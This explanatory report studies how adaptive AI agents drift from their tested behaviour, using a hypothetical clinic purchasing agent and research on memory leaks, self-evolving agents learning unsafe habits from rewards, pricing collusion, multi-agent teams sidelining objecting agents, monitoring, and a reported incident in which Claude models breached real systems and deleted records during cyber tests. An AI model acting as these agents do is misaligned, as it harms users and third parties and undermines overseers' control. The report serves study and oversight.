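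Menon and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted towards low-emission stocks. They gave its history to each of the other models, which ran the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although neither had drifted on its own. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Results for most models varied widely from run to run, and each experiment had only ten runs, so the exact ranking of the models is uncertain. A smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

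The models and their instructions were the same in both tests. The clinic could create the same conditions by accident if it replaced a weak purchasing agent with a better one and let the new agent read the old one's orders.

### When the agent has changed since the test

An agent that stores memories may no longer be the one the firm tested, because the notes it reads before acting have changed, even if its language model is the same. If every trial order began with an empty memory, the 3,000 trials tested the agent only as it was on its first day at the clinic.

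Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) report the experiment most relevant to a clinic in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They simulated an office assistant for a medical practice, with about 4,000 harmless interactions about refills, laboratory results and appointments. After every 200 interactions, they copied its memory and ran the same 40 test requests with that copy, without letting the assistant store anything from the test. They also ran each request on the same model without memory. They attributed a failure to memory only if the model responded safely without it and the unsafe content could be traced to something the assistant had stored.

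Failures generally rose as memory grew. In this scenario and a similar one at a university, designs that searched widely through old records reached failure rates of about 30–50%, while a design that mostly used recent records stayed at around 10–20%. These rates are much higher than a real practice should expect, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues picked requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot. Rates on randomly chosen requests were lower but also rose with memory.

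In one example, an assistant has stored notes about a patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant copies the first patient's details into its reply. Nobody attacked the assistant, and no single note had to be harmful for this to happen. A privacy test on the first day could not have revealed the problem, because the assistant had not yet stored any details to copy.

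The comparison with a memoryless model matters because the inputs can change too. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the American energy company, violations increased as the company approached collapse. They also increased for an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. A firm that tracked only the total number of violations might have blamed the agent's memory for the effect of more sensitive emails.

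Memory can also change how cautious an agent is. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, 70 ordinary conversations of 24 turns each. They then checked its stored files for new habits, such as asking for confirmation less often or using more powerful tools by default. They found such habits with all four language models they tried. On their harm scale, one model scored 4.52 after routine chats and 4.64 after the most harmful of four kinds of deliberate attack.

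The score measures risky text in the agent's files, not harm that anyone suffered, and it tends to rate edits as more serious than human judges do. The conversations were also artificial, although 50 based on real chats produced a similar but smaller effect. At the clinic, a manager who said "just go ahead" about one urgent order might later find that the agent had recorded this as a general rule.

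### Agents that improve themselves

Some experimental agents use their experience to get better at their tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this made them less safe. A programming agent worked through a standard set of software tasks for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its input.

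The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Their records showed that after round 50 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it learned from this to associate refunds with good ratings. Ten questions is a small test, but the result suggests that stable test results may give little warning of a collapse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same general process, in which an agent saves actions that earned good feedback and copies them when a later task looks similar.

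Agents that retrain their models can change more gradually. When Shao and colleagues had two small models train on tasks the models had generated themselves, safety scores fell over 200 training steps. The scores could fall even without openly harmful training data. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Other agents write new tools and keep them for later tasks. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, where a tool made for a harmless first task could cause a security problem if reused in the second. Across eight language models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. The clinic's agent might write a program for sharing invoices with suppliers and later use it on a file containing patients' names.

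These studies used models that developers have since replaced, and several of the studies were designed to provoke failures. Newer models may do much better, as they did when Menon and colleagues repeated the earlier drift experiment. But a better score on an agent that has not yet been used would not show how it behaves after months of use.

### Runtime behavioural drift

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call changes in an agent's behaviour while it is in use "runtime behavioral drift", and ask when such a change requires a new legal assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must assess high-risk systems before selling them, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose.

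Nannini and colleagues separate three cases:

- **Anticipated adaptation** is not a substantial modification. An agent can choose among listed tools or use information from the current session, provided that the developer foresaw, tested and documented this.
- **Continuous learning** may be one if the agent updates its model after release in ways the assessment did not cover.
- **Emergent drift** is the hardest case. The agent may find new ways to combine its tools, move beyond its documented uses, or build up a memory that gradually changes what it does.

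The glove order would be anticipated adaptation if the firm had tested the agent with new suppliers. If the agent's notes gradually led it to stop comparing prices, that would be closer to emergent drift. There may be no single note that made it a different system, which fits poorly with a law designed around separate events such as software updates.

Randomness makes drift harder to detect. If the agent pays too much for gloves in June, the firm needs to know whether it might have done the same in January. Nannini and colleagues argue that nobody can tell unless the developer has saved versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules and can run them again. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift do not meet the Act's requirements. This is their interpretation, not a court ruling, and a purchasing agent would not necessarily count as high-risk.

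Reed and colleagues borrow the term but link it to an agent's freedom to choose its own means. That freedom can produce surprises on the first day, before any drift. This matters to the clinic because deleting the agent's memory might undo drift but would leave the agent just as free to choose a supplier.

There is little evidence about drift in real workplaces. Nannini and colleagues cite Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) as an empirical study, but it modelled 847 simulated workflows. Its reported fall in successful tasks, from 87.3% to 50.6%, is a projection, not a measurement of agents at work.

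### Can adaptability make an agent safer?

Engineers make agents adaptable so they can cope with surprises. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, point out that ordinary AI systems often need retraining when changes in the world invalidate what they learned. An adaptable agent may carry on without it. If the clinic's usual supplier went bankrupt, a fixed program might keep sending it orders until the gloves ran out, while the agent would probably find another supplier within minutes.

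Suppose a clinic orders gloves through a fixed program and runs out whenever the supplier fails, which happens in two weeks out of 100. Anyone who knows the program can predict these shortages. An agent that finds another supplier might cause harm in only one week out of 200, but in a way nobody had thought of. The agent would cause harm a quarter as often, but the clinic's manager would find that harm harder to predict.

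These numbers are invented, and Flehmig and colleagues make a conceptual argument, without an experiment to show how often adaptation helps. They also think that current agents adapt too poorly to be reliable in unpredictable surroundings. Still, they are right that more predictable behaviour is not always safer. A test that penalised every change in behaviour would favour the program that kept writing to a bankrupt company.

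The benefits also differ between kinds of adaptability. The agent needs to replan to deal with the bankruptcy, but it does not need to remember a year of old emails. Memory can even make an agent less responsive to new information. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, an agent used an old postcode from memory although the current conversation contained a correction. When Menon and colleagues changed a fund's goal from profit to low emissions after 15 steps, two models kept pursuing profit, apparently because of the history they had built up.

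### Freezing, retesting and monitoring

The clinic could try to keep the agent it tested by having the firm freeze it, which means fixing the version of the language model, the instructions and the list of tools, and clearing the memory after each order. This would prevent most changes in the agent itself, and the clinic would lose only what the agent had learned about its suppliers. But a frozen agent still replans and responds to its context, so it can behave in new ways when suppliers, prices or emails change. Freezing also delays improvements, including safety fixes.

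A less strict approach is to let the agent change and then retest it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method could serve as a model, since it runs the same requests on saved copies of the memory and compares the results with those from an agent without memory. Unlike an update to the language model, changes in memory don't provide an obvious time to retest, so an agent like the one in the refund experiment could pass one test and become unsafe before the next.

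Each retest would also need another 3,000 trials without a harmful order to support the same 0.1% limit. With 300 such trials, the limit would be about 1%. If the firm had 1,000 customers whose agents had each built up their own memories, testing every agent fully once would take three million trials. Testing a few typical memories would take fewer trials, but the firm would have to assume that the others were similar.

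Monitoring an agent's real work can catch changes between tests. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) argues that existing compliance frameworks lack this monitoring, because companies declare a system compliant when they deploy it and never check the declaration against the system's later behaviour. Nannini and colleagues propose continuously comparing an agent's behaviour with a record from its original assessment, and reassessing the agent when the difference passes a set threshold.

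Flehmig and colleagues suggest monitoring in two layers. The first detects inputs unlike those the system learned from. The second shows a human operator how the system is handling them, so the operator can tell a successful adaptation from a failure. This avoids treating every change as a fault, but it relies on a person to judge unfamiliar cases, possibly many times a day.

Some monitors check memory directly. Xu and colleagues built one that reviews each change to an agent's stored files and reverses risky ones. It cut their harm score almost to zero for less than half a US cent per run, but it also reversed roughly 50–60% of the harmless changes. They suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes, but this could add to the requests that the clinic's manager approves without reading. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor, which examines memories just before the agent uses them, caught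 97% of the failures in the medical scenario. Judging by its other scores, nearly half its warnings were false.

Notes that look harmless can still lead an agent to cause harm. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes research in which experiences that were safe separately became harmful when an agent used them together. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories, follows one of them and leaks a user's login details while reporting a successful booking. Checking which memory looks suspicious may not identify the cause. Removing each memory in turn and rerunning the task would identify it, but this is too slow during real work, so *DriftGuard* trains a detector to estimate the result.

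Monitoring also needs enough orders to reveal a rare harm. A clinic that places 100 orders a year would take 30 years to reach 3,000. The software firm could learn much faster by combining records from all its customers, if they agreed to share them. But the more each agent had adapted to its own clinic, the less the firm could learn about it from other clinics' records.

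## How does complexity hide the routes to harm?

Even if the software firm kept the clinic's purchasing agent from changing, nobody could test everything the agent might do. It can use its tools in many orders, and the outcome also depends on suppliers, banks and other companies' software. Complexity comes from several sources, although Pan and colleagues treat it as one property, and a precaution against one source may do nothing about another.

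### Four kinds of complexity

Complexity can come from the agent's goal. "Keep the clinic supplied at a reasonable price" is more complex than "buy ten boxes of gloves", because the agent has to weigh price against delivery time and stock. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers, who found it harder to make agents reliable as tasks became more complex.

The range of actions available to an agent is a separate source of complexity. An agent with a payment card and an email account can take more actions, and combine them in more ways, than one that only searches for prices. IMDA's working group adds that a larger range of actions can make bad outcomes more serious.

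An agent with a simple goal may still have complex surroundings. The clinic's agent deals with changing prices, emails from strangers and a stock database that staff also edit. Ten of the developers in Lee and colleagues' study worried about the systems their agents connected to. The company's cybersecurity team flagged one agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a computer.

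The system may have many parts from many suppliers, including models, tools and other agents. One developer said that having multiple agents meant "multiple points of failure".

Complexity is different from opacity, which is when people cannot find out how a system works. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) lists the two as separate challenges. The clinic's rule for blocking online bookings is simple, but patients who have never read it cannot predict when it will block them. Publishing the rule would solve that problem. If the software firm published every instruction and tool description in the purchasing agent, people would understand each part better, but they still could not work through every way the parts might combine.

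### A trillion sequences

Suppose an agent can take any of ten actions at each of twelve steps. The number of possible sequences is

10¹² = 1,000,000,000,000, or a trillion.

A million different tests would cover one sequence in a million. At one test a second, testing every sequence would take about 32,000 years. Adding an eleventh action would roughly triple the number of sequences, to 3.1 trillion. The true number is higher still, because these counts treat every payment as the same action, regardless of amount or recipient.

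However, most of these sequences will never occur. An agent is unlikely to make twelve payments in a row, or to record a delivery before it has ordered anything. If nearly all real orders follow a few hundred sequences, a million realistic tests could cover each one many times.

People can also rule out whole classes of outcome without examining sequences one at a time. A £500 weekly limit on the clinic's card applies to all trillion sequences. One developer in Lee and colleagues' study blocked a combination of tools so that an agent with access to a confidential sales database could never pass the database's contents to Google Search. Ten tools make only 45 pairs, which one person could review in an afternoon.

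Systems safety engineers use a similar method. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that they look for hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to a loss, and either redesign the system to remove them or add controls that return it to normal. At the clinic, one hazard is that the agent can read patients' records and email outsiders in the same task. Thousands of sequences of steps might lead from there to a leak, but the firm could remove the hazard without listing any of them.

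This answers the trillion-sequence argument well when someone has thought of the class of outcome and software can recognise it. It helps less with the latex gloves, because the order looks like any other to someone who doesn't know about the patient's allergy. Rare sequences also matter when many clinics use the same agent. Many of these sequences would probably arise after something had already gone wrong, such as a supplier failing to deliver, because an agent then has the most reason to try something unusual.

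### When every part works

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" (1984) concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack to absorb it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarises the theory's conclusion that minor failures in such systems can interact in unforeseen ways and cause a disaster, even if each part seems to work as intended. For example, the clinic is less tightly coupled to its suppliers if it keeps a month's supply of gloves, and more tightly coupled if an agent pays within seconds of receiving an email.

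*Unsafe at any AUC* points out that designers who foresee a failure will probably change the system to prevent it. The failures left in a carefully designed system therefore tend to be the ones its designers missed.

Calling a system complex and tightly coupled does not show how it will fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI has to explain which interactions matter.

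This kind of interaction could arise if the clinic's new glove supplier started using a pricing agent. The pricing agent raises the price by 10% whenever it receives a large or growing order. The clinic's agent treats a price rise as a sign that prices may rise further, so it orders 20% more before the next increase.

| Order | Price per box | Boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5.40 | 50 | £270 |
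| 2 | £5.94 | 60 | £356 |
| 3 | £6.53 | 72 | £470 |
| 4 | £7.19 | 86 | £618 |

By the sixth order, the clinic would be spending about £1,080, four times the original amount, although it used no more gloves than before. Both agents are following sensible business advice. Testing the clinic's agent against steady prices would not reveal the problem, nor would testing the pricing agent against steady demand. The £500 card limit would block the fourth order.

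Miehling and colleagues argue for studying agents as whole systems. They think AI developers focus too much on what individual models can do and overlook behaviour that arises when agents interact with people, their surroundings and one another.

One of their examples is delegation. When an agent gives part of a task to another agent, it sets that agent's goal. Together, the two have some freedom to choose goals, even though a human set the original one and each agent seems free to choose only its means. The longer the chain of delegation, the less the human's instruction constrains the goals at the end. For example, "Keep the clinic supplied at a reasonable price" might become "find the lowest price per box", and then "find sellers who discount very large orders".

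Miehling and colleagues' argument is conceptual and draws largely on research in fields such as psychology and biology. They also expect interaction to make systems more capable, for instance by letting agents compare how confident they are. Studying the whole system could therefore reveal unexpected benefits as well as harms.

### Ordering and pricing experiments

Supply chains are convenient for studying interaction because their problems are much older than AI. In the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order stock from the next company in the chain. Small changes in customer demand usually grow into large swings in orders further up the chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

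In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the four players with AI agents. They ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model, keeping customer demand identical. With Qwen-3 4B, the best model they tried, the chain's cost averaged 1,585 in the game's units but reached 2,847 in the worst run. With GPT-5 mini, it averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644.

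Long and colleagues found that in the Qwen runs, the retailer's orders varied little between runs, while the distributor's and factory's varied much more. The differences grew over the weeks because an unusual early order changed the stock that later decisions depended on. Having each agent generate 10 or even 100 answers and choose the most common one did not help. Long and colleagues concluded that the agents lacked a stable ordering policy, so repeated answers tended to repeat the same faults.

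Yet the Qwen agents cost 77% less than teams of students playing the same game. A company might reasonably prefer them for their lower average cost, even though it could not tell in advance which runs would go badly.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models and a different four-company chain. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and at the far end of the chain the variance of orders was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. No model made more than seven forbidden orders in 288 decisions, so most of the swings came from orders that the rules allowed. A firm that checked only whether each agent obeyed the rules would have missed the problem.

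The results also varied greatly between runs. In two games with the same model and customer demand, the figure at the far end of the chain was 8 in one and 134 in the other. Amar used only three patterns of demand, too few to show how a particular model would respond to a disruption. A standard textbook ordering rule produced a figure of 41 without any AI, so much of the instability came from the chain itself. Interaction can also help. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites research in which agents reduced the bullwhip effect by negotiating with one another.

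Pricing agents can harm people outside the system. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents sell competing products in a simulated market. They told some agents to maximise long-term profit and others to focus only on the short term. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, but they often settled on high prices.

| Agents selling in the market | Price above the competitive level |
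|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-term agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less price data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

If the competitive price of gloves were £5.40, a 22% increase would bring it to £6.59. Each selling agent would earn its owner more money, as instructed, and the clinic would pay the higher price. Economists have long known that competitors can keep prices high without an explicit agreement, so the kind of harm was familiar. Keppo and colleagues used economic theory to predict that differences in patience and data would weaken the effect. But a supplier could not judge how its pricing agent would affect prices without knowing what its competitors were using. Adding a third patient agent even raised prices, though adding a fourth and fifth lowered them.

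A safeguard can also change the behaviour of the agent it is meant to control. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buying agents negotiated with selling agents. Buyers with larger budgets tended to accept any price below their limit instead of bargaining further, and the average price reduction differed by nearly 9% between the most and least favourable budgets. The clinic might therefore pay more if it wrote its £500 limit into the agent's instructions. A limit enforced only by the bank would cap the clinic's losses without giving the agent a figure to settle for.

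Agents can also cause harm by behaving alike. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may adopt the same strategy without communicating. If a thousand clinics used the same purchasing agent, they might all switch to the same cheap supplier on the same morning and exhaust its stock, a risk that no clinic could discover by testing its own agent.

### Teams of agents

Developers often divide one task among several agents, which can check one another's work but may still behave less ethically as a team than a single agent would. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which commercial success conflicted with ethics, ten in business consultancy and two in software. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents achieved better business results than a single agent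 but behaved less ethically. Human raters scored the ethics of the consultancy proposals from 0 to 1, giving the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

Shen and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting profits, tended to ignore ethical questions that a single agent considered when it handled the whole task. Some agents objected, but the other agents stopped emailing them and finished the proposals without them. In a task about recommending news, one agent approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation, although its own algorithm was more balanced. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a similar danger, in which agents spread errors because they rely on one another.

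The result depended on the model and the task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in consultancy fell from 0.48 to 0.05, and the gap in a sepsis treatment task almost disappeared. The gap in the news task stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found little or no consistent gap in the GPT models they tested. A developer therefore cannot assume that a team will behave worse than one agent, or that a better model will fix the problem.

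Many failures in teams of agents have more ordinary causes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records from seven systems for building such teams and identified 14 types of failure. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of the failures involved specification and design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% involved breakdowns between agents, such as missing information or conflicting assumptions. A careful reviewer could find an unclear role by reading the design before the agents interact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that researchers still don't understand well how such agents interact.

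### Knowledge in separate places

Complexity also hides harm when the facts needed to foresee it are spread across several organisations. The AI company might know that its model sometimes misreads pack sizes in tables. The software firm might know that its agent reads suppliers' price lists as tables. The clinic might know that its new supplier lists some prices by the box and others by the carton. Someone who knew all three facts could easily foresee that the agent might order the wrong quantity, but each organisation knows only one.

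According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations and users know their own work, while the firms in between adapt models for the settings where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developers.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why users may not learn of a risk. Other companies may keep what they know confidential, they may not know they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when the parts work together. The clinic could ask for information in its contract with the software firm, but it would have to know what to ask for. As Reed and colleagues accept, the clinic could still foresee general categories of harm, such as wrong payments.

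Knowledge can also be divided within one company. Fifteen of the developers in Lee and colleagues' study said they had limited ownership of risks from parts built by other teams, or from work they saw as outside their role. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a security weakness. The other team did not consider the weakness a priority, so the developer's team had to look for a way around it.

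The list of parts may not exist before a task begins. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes agents that select other companies' agents to help them during a task. The clinic's agent might bring in one agent to compare prices, which then brings in another to check delivery times. This combination would form without any person choosing it, and the clinic might never learn which agents took part.

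Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open settings where no central authority governs the agents. The clinic and its supplier may be in an open setting. The clinic can restrict its own agent, but it cannot inspect the supplier's pricing agent or order the supplier to change it.

### Fewer tools, narrower permissions and better records

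Removing tools is the most direct way to reduce the number of possible sequences. With five actions instead of ten, an agent has about 244 million possible twelve-step sequences instead of a trillion. Eight of the developers in Lee and colleagues' study limited which tools their agents could use or how they could use them. One warned that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". If the clinic's agent could not search the web, it might never find a fraudulent supplier, but it also could not find a new one when the usual supplier went bankrupt. Limiting the clinic agent's tools also would not make the supplier's pricing agent easier to predict.

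Narrowing an agent's permissions often reduces its usefulness less than removing a tool entirely. The clinic's agent needs the stock database to buy gloves, but not patients' medical records. If it cannot open those records, it cannot copy them into an email, whatever sequence of actions it takes. Nine of the developers in Lee and colleagues' study controlled their agents' access to data or tools, in some cases by giving an agent only the permissions of the person using it.

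Long and colleagues tested a simple restriction of this kind in the Beer Game by giving each agent a fixed budget. The budget reduced total costs by 3% to 41%, depending on the model. For the least stable model, it cut the variation between runs from 46% of the average cost to 37%, so it prevented some extreme orders but left much of the instability. Permissions also need checking across the whole system. If one agent can read patients' records and another can email suppliers, a message from the first to the second could lead to the leak that each agent's permissions were supposed to prevent.

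Action logs are more useful for explaining harm than for foreseeing it. Srinivasan wants the law to require a record whenever one agent passes work to another. The record would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Without these records, an injured person may not be able to show where the harm began, and a court would struggle to decide who should pay.

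Even a detailed log can be misleading. In Amar's first round of games, 22 of one model's 288 calls failed, and the software recorded each failure as a decision to order nothing. Anyone reading that log would have blamed the agent for choices it never made. Amar then changed the software to record failed calls separately.

One company's log also covers only part of an interaction. The clinic's records would show its agent buying more gloves as prices rose, and the supplier's would show its agent raising prices as orders grew. Someone would need both sets of records to see the whole loop, but the supplier has good reason to keep its pricing secret.

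Past failures may be a poor guide to the next one because, as Reed and colleagues point out, an agent may not act the same way again. They also warn that careful monitoring creates evidence of what a company knew, which gives companies a reason to monitor less. But somebody who reads the logs in time can still spot a problem. If the clinic's manager noticed glove orders rising from 50 boxes to 60 and then 72, she could stop the next order without knowing that the supplier had a pricing agent.

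## What do interviews, experiments and incidents show about human foresight?

If the clinic's manager stops a strange run of glove orders, she relies on her own judgment about what might go wrong. Most of the evidence that such judgment fails with agents comes from arguments and from tests of the agents. There is less evidence about how well people foresee problems, but researchers have asked developers what they worry about and tested how well people can predict a model's mistakes. Several incidents in 2026 also show what AI companies had and had not anticipated.

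### What 35 developers worried about

In the most detailed study of developers, Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 at IBM from different product teams. All had built agents for users and had worked on reducing the risks. Customer support and information technology were the most common fields, with seven developers each.

Before the interview, each developer described their product and picked the three principles that concerned them most from a list that included privacy, fairness and reliability. They then rated how relevant known agent risks from the AI Risk Atlas, a published catalogue, were to the product. During the interview, which lasted about an hour, developers recalled recent discussions in their teams and ranked five risks by importance. They also drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk that their team had tried to reduce.

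A bow-tie diagram has the risk in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. For the clinic's agent, the risk might be a wrong payment, with a misread price list and a fraudulent email as causes, and lost money and a shortage of gloves as consequences. The developer adds preventive controls against the causes and protective controls against the consequences. A check for misread prices prevents only wrong payments that start with that mistake. A right to a refund limits the loss even if the developer never thought of the cause.

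Lee and colleagues linked the developers' concerns to the properties of their agents, treating complex goals and complex surroundings separately:

| Property | Risk | Developers who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent breaks the rules it was given | 8 |
| Adaptability | Nobody can reproduce what the agent did | 8 |
| Complex goals | The agent gets things wrong | 19 |
| Complex surroundings | Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |

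One developer feared that an autonomous agent could break its rules, so that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". Another, discussing complex goals, required an IT agent to succeed at least 80% of the time, because errors in one step carried over into the next and an agent that succeeded less often would harm the system it was supposed to help.

Other common worries came from deploying agents. Sixteen developers said it was hard to explain or trace what an agent had done, and 14 worried about leaks of confidential or personal information. Eight were unsure who would be responsible for an agent's actions. One thought an office worker should take the blame if the tool worked badly, while another did not want anyone to lose their job over an agent's mistake.

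Lee and colleagues identified ten agent risks in the interviews. The developers were able to name three that the AI Risk Atlas, a specialist catalogue, did not fully cover: agents breaking their rules, errors that build up across a system, and delays that build up in the same way.

The developers paid less attention to harms outside their products. Lee and colleagues cite a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the main concerns about AI. The developers did not treat either as central, and when they discussed personal data, it was often because a leak would worry clients. Lee and colleagues conclude that the teams looked for risks in ways that centred on the product, not that the developers were unaware of these other harms. Nine developers also said that agents were too new for their organisations to have established practices or expertise,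 and one had "zero resources available".

### Making agents less agentic

Developers did not always act on the risks they recognised. They prioritised risks that threatened the product, such as poor performance or users losing trust, and 22 of them said safeguards added to engineering costs. One developer put off dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust, because that work belonged to a later stage of the product plan.

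When developers did act, they often restricted the properties that made the product an agent. Fifteen developers limited adaptability, for example by fixing some of the agent's actions or responses in advance. One of them was the developer who had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries. By the time of the interview, the agent ran as a "predefined workflow". Seven limited autonomy by having users confirm or revise actions, and five gave their agents easier or narrower tasks.

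Lee and colleagues see a tension between companies making products more agentic and their developers reducing the risks by making them less so. However, the study does not show that making agents less agentic was the developers' main method. Fourteen developers checked whether the agent's actions or results were correct, and 14 used ordinary software precautions such as backups and code reviews, neither of which necessarily makes an agent less agentic. Five let their agents reflect on their work and try again, which if anything gives an agent more to do by itself.

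Developers who cannot list every way an agent could cause a harm have good reason to restrict a property such as its autonomy. But they may also restrict it because that is the quickest fix, so the restriction does not prove that they lacked foresight.

Seventeen of the developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves relied on language models. Ten found it hard to assess risks. One, whose agent dealt with legal questions, said there was "almost no way" to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

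All these findings come from one company and from developers' own accounts. Lee and colleagues chose people with experience of reducing risks, who were probably more alert to them than most. The developers had also read a list of risks before the interview, which may have reminded them of some. The counts show only how many developers raised a subject. Although 19 mentioned inaccuracy and eight mentioned broken rules, complex goals are not necessarily more dangerous than autonomy. Above all, nobody compared the developers' worries with what their agents later did, so the interviews can't show which harms they had missed.

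### Guessing where a model will succeed

Experiments can compare people's expectations with results. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a model's performance on one question to its likely performance on another. They collected 19,000 examples covering 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions. People generalised consistently enough for software to predict their judgments.

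The models sometimes failed where people expected them to succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a clinic has 100 office tasks. A weak model can do 40 of them, but the manager has seen it make silly mistakes and trusts it with only 30. It gets 29 right. A stronger model can do 80, and the manager is so impressed that she trusts it with 95. It gets 80 right and 15 wrong. If each success is worth £10 and each mistake costs £100, the results are:

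- weak model: 29 × £10 − 1 × £100 = £190 gained;
- stronger model: 80 × £10 − 15 × £100 = £700 lost.

If each mistake cost only £10, the stronger model would be worth £650 to the clinic and the weaker one £280. The manager's foresight about the stronger model is the same at either cost, but it matters much more when mistakes are expensive.

The models in this study are now old, and they answered questions rather than acting as agents. Newer models may fail at different tasks, and people may have learned more about them since. People could still wrongly infer one ability from another when they use agents. For example, a manager who has watched an agent negotiate skilfully with a supplier may assume that it can also tell a box from a carton.

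### Forecasting failures that testing never produced

Statistical methods can sometimes predict failures that nobody has seen. A model may answer the same query in different ways, so each query has some probability of producing a particular harmful output, and for most queries that probability is tiny. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) examined the riskiest queries in a test and measured how quickly queries became rarer as this probability rose. It then extended the pattern to estimate how often even riskier queries would appear after release.

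The clinic's software firm could similarly test 1,000 orders, running each one many times to estimate its risk. Suppose it finds the pattern in the first three rows below.

| Risk of a harmful action | Share of orders with at least this risk |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 (forecast) |

The firm tested only 1,000 orders, so it probably would not have seen one with a 10% risk. But if the pattern continues, it should expect about ten such orders in every 100,000 real ones. The real method uses a more careful curve than this example does.

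In the 2025 experiments, the method effectively predicted how often risky queries would occur, even when none had appeared in testing. A common alternative to the method's curve moderately underestimated the most extreme risks, and therefore drastically underestimated how often they would occur.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar statistics to estimate the chance that at least one query will exceed a chosen level of risk. This chance grows with the number of orders, much as it does with unreviewed steps. In the clinic's case, one order in 10,000 has a risk of at least 10%. A group of clinics that places 5,000 orders therefore has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of placing at least one such order. With 30,000 orders, the chance is 95%.

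These methods suggest that people can foresee a failure before it happens. However, they can forecast how often a failure will occur only after someone has chosen which failure to measure. A firm that had never thought of latex allergies would not have counted orders for latex gloves as harmful. Like ordinary test results, the forecasts also become less reliable when an agent adapts.

### Breaches during cybersecurity tests

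In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed study of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to find a secret piece of data on a target computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

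In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its similarly named fictional target, downloaded data about the company's users and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of programs, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Anthropic traced the incidents to "biased reasoning", a model's tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify its actions, and "recklessness", continuing with a task even when this could cause harm. The company did not regard these as new kinds of failure because it had already described milder forms of both in reports on earlier models.

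Anthropic had not foreseen the route. Its tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. The severity of the behaviour also surprised the company. People can therefore know about a kind of failure and still badly misjudge how much damage it might do.

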